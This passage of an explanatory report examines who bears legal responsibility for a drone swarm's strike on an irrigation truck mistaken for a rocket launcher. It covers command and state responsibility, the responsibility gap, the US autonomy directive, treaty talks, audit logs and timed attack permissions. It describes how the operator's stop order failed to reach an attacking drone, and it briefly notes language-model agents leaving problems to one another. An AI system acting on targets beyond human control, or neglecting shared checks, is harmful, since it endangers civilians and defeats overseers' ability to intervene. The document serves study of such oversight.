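Drone 5 can't meet the first condition, because a crime requires a guilty state of mind and a drone legally has none. Without a crime by a subordinate, the commander isn't liable under this rule. The third condition doesn't fit either, since a commander can repair or ground a drone but can't court-martial it. The present rule punishes commanders for tolerating crimes. Some scholars have proposed extending it to machines by analogy, but that would mean punishing commanders for accidents.

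The commander's knowledge of the irrigation truck therefore bears on whether the commander took proper precautions, but it doesn't show that subordinates were about to commit a crime. A commander who sends out a group knowing that it can't tell launchers from farm trucks is directly responsible for that decision. Command responsibility would still apply to the people in the unit. If operators regularly saw civilian vehicles on their screens and let the attacks go ahead, a commander who knew and did nothing could be responsible for their crimes.

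Drone 3 led the group, but it didn't legally become a superior. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". When drone 3 reassigned the attack, it acted on the operator's authorisation and had no authority of its own. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States and Russia, endorsed the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

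That principle rules out blaming the drone, but it doesn't assign specific duties to the people in a unit. An article on algorithmic targeting on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, contains five draft procedures for units to use because formal doctrine doesn't yet provide them.

### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a victim doesn't have to show which soldier or component was at fault. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), which largely reflect customary law, require only that the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy to establish here because soldiers launched the drones. A breach is harder to establish because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target violates the rule of distinction.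 The missing image and the untested reassignment would help to show that this mistake wasn't reasonable.

If there was a breach, the state owes reparation to the injured side. In practice, the families of the two dead civilians may find no court that can hear their claim.

Article 36 of the Additional Protocol also requires states to determine, before any attack takes place, whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A reviewer who examined drone 5 alone would find that it flies to the right place and reports vehicles accurately. The flaw appears only when drone 3 interprets drone 5's report, so the review has to cover the group and its message formats. It also has to cover later changes. When soldiers on Salisbury Plain retrained their recognition models and shared them across three armies, they changed the part of the system that determines what counts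 as a target.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly answer for some of the deaths that autonomous weapons cause. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. Sparrow considered three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned that the system could make wrong choices. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict or control what it will do.
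- The commander sent the machine but didn't choose this target, and couldn't have known that it would.
- The machine can't be punished in any meaningful way, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow argued that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. He compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but can't bear full responsibility for what they do.

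Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that people remain responsible for deciding to deploy a system. A commander doesn't control where each artillery shell lands either, but is still responsible for firing into a crowded town. This reply works well when the danger is foreseeable. Sparrow had considered the artillery comparison and thought it failed once the machine chose its own targets, because the commander then accepts a risk beyond the known spread of shells.

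Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a different solution in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A person of high enough rank could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, and the army shouldn't deploy it if nobody agrees. That would settle who has to explain a strike, resign or accept a penalty. But volunteering may not make someone guilty of a death they couldn't have foreseen, and an army could choose a scapegoat. The proposal makes most sense if the person who signs also sees the test results and can refuse deployment.

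In the valley strike, people chose to leave out the image, to count a match as an identification and to skip the test that would have revealed the mistake. They could have foreseen the danger of each choice, so the strike isn't really Sparrow's case. But each of them contributed only a little, and perhaps none contributed enough for serious blame.

### What changes when a group decides

Investigators often ask whether an accident would have happened without a particular act. This test can fail when a group decides by vote. Suppose an attack needs three votes out of four and all four drones vote for it. If any one drone had voted against it, the attack would still have gone ahead, so by this test no single vote caused the attack, even though the four together did.

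The order in which messages arrived can also be the cause. If drone 4's battery warning had reached drone 3 a minute earlier, drone 3 would have assigned the attack to drone 5 at the start, perhaps with the image attached. To reproduce the strike in a laboratory, investigators would need every message and the order in which each drone received them.

Testers cannot try every combination of states in a large group of drones beforehand. If each drone can be in one of six states, such as searching, relaying or attacking, then five drones have $6^5 = 7{,}776$ combinations and twenty have about 3.7 quadrillion. Testers have to pick the combinations that seem most dangerous, and a reassignment during an attack should be among the first they test.

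When the components come from different companies, each can show that its own product met its specification. The Pentagon is asking for several vendors' software in one group under its Swarm Forge programme, so mistakes like the one over "match" are a foreseeable risk. Unless the contract makes one company responsible for how the parts work together, the state that combined them is responsible. Language-model agents in teams tend to leave problems to one another, so adding more of them to check the result might not have caught the mistake.

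The people involved are still responsible for what they knew in advance. A state that fields a group of machines too complex to test fully is taking a known risk. But after a strike, it may be much easier to show that the system was unsafe than to show who made it unsafe.

### What the US directive covers

The United States has the most detailed public rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every target.

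Much depends on who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it, even if a person is supervising and can override it. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. Applied to attacks described earlier, the definitions would give these results:

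| Attack | What the person selected | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Five drones and a tank in Maryland | Five marked points on one tank | Semi-autonomous |
| June tests of Swarm Forge | Each target that the drones proposed | Semi-autonomous |
| Ukrainian drones and a trench | Possibly only a zone to search | Autonomous, if nobody chose the position |
| The truck in the valley | Any rocket launcher in an area | Autonomous |

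The directive doesn't bind Ukraine, but under its terms the group would have counted as semi-autonomous if the operator had selected the truck, even if drone 3 had then reassigned the attack among the drones ten times. The directive has no separate rule for machines that reassign attacks among themselves.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or crewed vehicle against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If developers substantially change the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment, the weapon may need approval again.

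Outsiders can't easily tell how the Pentagon's review process works in practice. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that year that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability.

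The directive's exclusion of unarmed platforms fits groups poorly. In the valley, the drone that misidentified the truck and the one that confirmed the attack were both unarmed. A reviewer could treat them as parts of drone 5's weapon system, but the text doesn't settle this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software behind an attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would clearly bring drones 2 and 3 within the review.

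The directive also requires testing for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that appears only when parts interact. Yet DefenseScoop lists "adaptive and emergent behaviors based on environmental feedback" among the features the Pentagon wanted from Swarm Forge. Developers can try to satisfy both by defining in advance which behaviours may change, but the original tests become less able to predict a group's behaviour as it adapts in the field.

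The White House memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but it doesn't specify how fast the correction has to work or what happens when the link is down.

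Congress was considering more specific requirements. Xiaodon Liang describes a Senate committee's draft from June that would require the military to keep records of target selection data and logic, provide ways to intervene in or end an attack, and build in fail-safes for manual control. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would cover incidents like the one involving the irrigation truck. It was uncertain whether the draft would become law, and the House version left more to the Pentagon. The same year's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for realistic weapons testing by two thirds.

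### Treaty talks and an unwritten understanding

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block a proposal that most support. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, at the Review Conference that ended on 21 November, the parties didn't authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. They gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

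The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers these weapons. Most participating governments thought this law wasn't written for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward".

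The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, disagreed and said in a statement that it regretted the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

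The ICRC has taken a more precise position since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and supervision that allows people to intervene in time. The authorisation in the valley specified an area, a target type and an end time, so it met some of these conditions. But it didn't limit the number of attacks, and the operator's intervention came too late to reach drone 5.

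The United States and China may also have reached an understanding. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's account, as Catherine Thorbecke describes it in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described, so nobody can check compliance. Even if both governments meant what Bessent said, "involved" could cover a person who approves each target or one who marks an area on a map and lets the drones choose targets within it.

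### Records that outlast the drones

An investigator of the valley strike would need more than a list of orders:

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The operator's signed authorisation | Were rocket launchers on the north bank permitted targets at the time? |
| Each reassignment, with the reports it relied on | Why did drone 5 attack, and who had identified the target? |
| Software versions and settings on every drone | Which rule for counting a "match" was in use? |
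| What the operator's screen showed, and when | Could the operator have recognised the pipes earlier? |
| The last order each drone received | Did the stop ever reach drone 5? |

The directive already requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. But a log that covered only target selection might not show that drone 3 relayed the task without the image.

Timestamps alone can put the records in the wrong order. If drone 5's clock ran two seconds fast, the merged log could show drone 3 confirming the attack before drone 5 reported a match, as if the lead drone had skipped the two-drone check. To prevent this, each record can list the numbers of the messages it relied on, so that drone 3's confirmation refers to drone 5's report even if the timestamps are wrong. Linking the records as a blockchain does would also keep anyone from removing one unnoticed.

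The log should record what the operator's screen showed, because an overloaded operator may approve requests without reading them. When the Defense Innovation Unit launched its orchestrator contest, the general leading the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. If the screen in the valley showed "launcher, two drones agree", it gave the operator a clear but false explanation.

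Drone 5 destroys itself in the attack, so its records have to be on other machines first. While it is in contact, it can send copies to all four of the others. Records from its final fifty seconds are harder to save because it is behind the ridge and can't send anything. A designer could prohibit a drone from starting its final dive until another machine confirms that it has stored the drone's record. A drone without contact would then have to turn away.

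These records would also change what commanders know. Once a log shows that the drones have mistaken pipes for launchers five times, a commander who keeps using them under the same rules can no longer claim that a sixth mistake was unexpected. Armies therefore have a reason to keep good logs, but individual officers may have a reason to avoid reading them unless someone has a duty to do so.

### A stop that works without a signal

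The operator's stop order failed for the same reason as the recall in the first example. The 2012 version of the US directive addressed part of this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after they lost communications. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost links, but it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must address. It also requires that if a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it break off or request the operator's input. Drone 5 attacked inside the area and before 15:00, so that requirement wouldn't have stopped it.

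Renewals like those suggested for drone 1's watch over the truck would have, if a drone needed a valid one to begin an attack. After the operator stops sending them, the longest time until the last possible impact is

$$T = L + \varepsilon + d$$

where $L$ is how long a renewal lasts, $\varepsilon$ is the largest amount by which a drone's clock may run slow, and $d$ is the length of the final dive, when it may be too late to turn away. With a 20-second renewal, a clock error of half a second and a six-second dive, that is 26.5 seconds. The expiry has to be a clock time. If it were "20 seconds after arrival", a renewal delayed on its way through the mesh would extend the permission.

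Drone 5 lost contact at 14:33:50, so its permission would have expired at 14:34:10, about 24 seconds before it began its dive. It would have turned away even if the operator had never opened the image. If it had stayed in contact and nobody had looked at the image, the renewals would have continued and the drone would still have hit the truck.

Jamming can also block renewals of a drone's permission to attack, so an army may want each renewal to last longer. If each lasts ten minutes, a drone could still strike more than ten minutes after the operator called off the attack. A commander who accepts that delay should also have to judge whether the area will stay clear of civilians for that long.

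Aborting an attack must also be safe. A quadcopter can fly home, but a glide bomb can't, so it needs a safe place to land. The Golden Horde planners chose a fail-safe location before release, which worked on a test range. In a populated area, someone has to check that the location is still empty when the bomb arrives.
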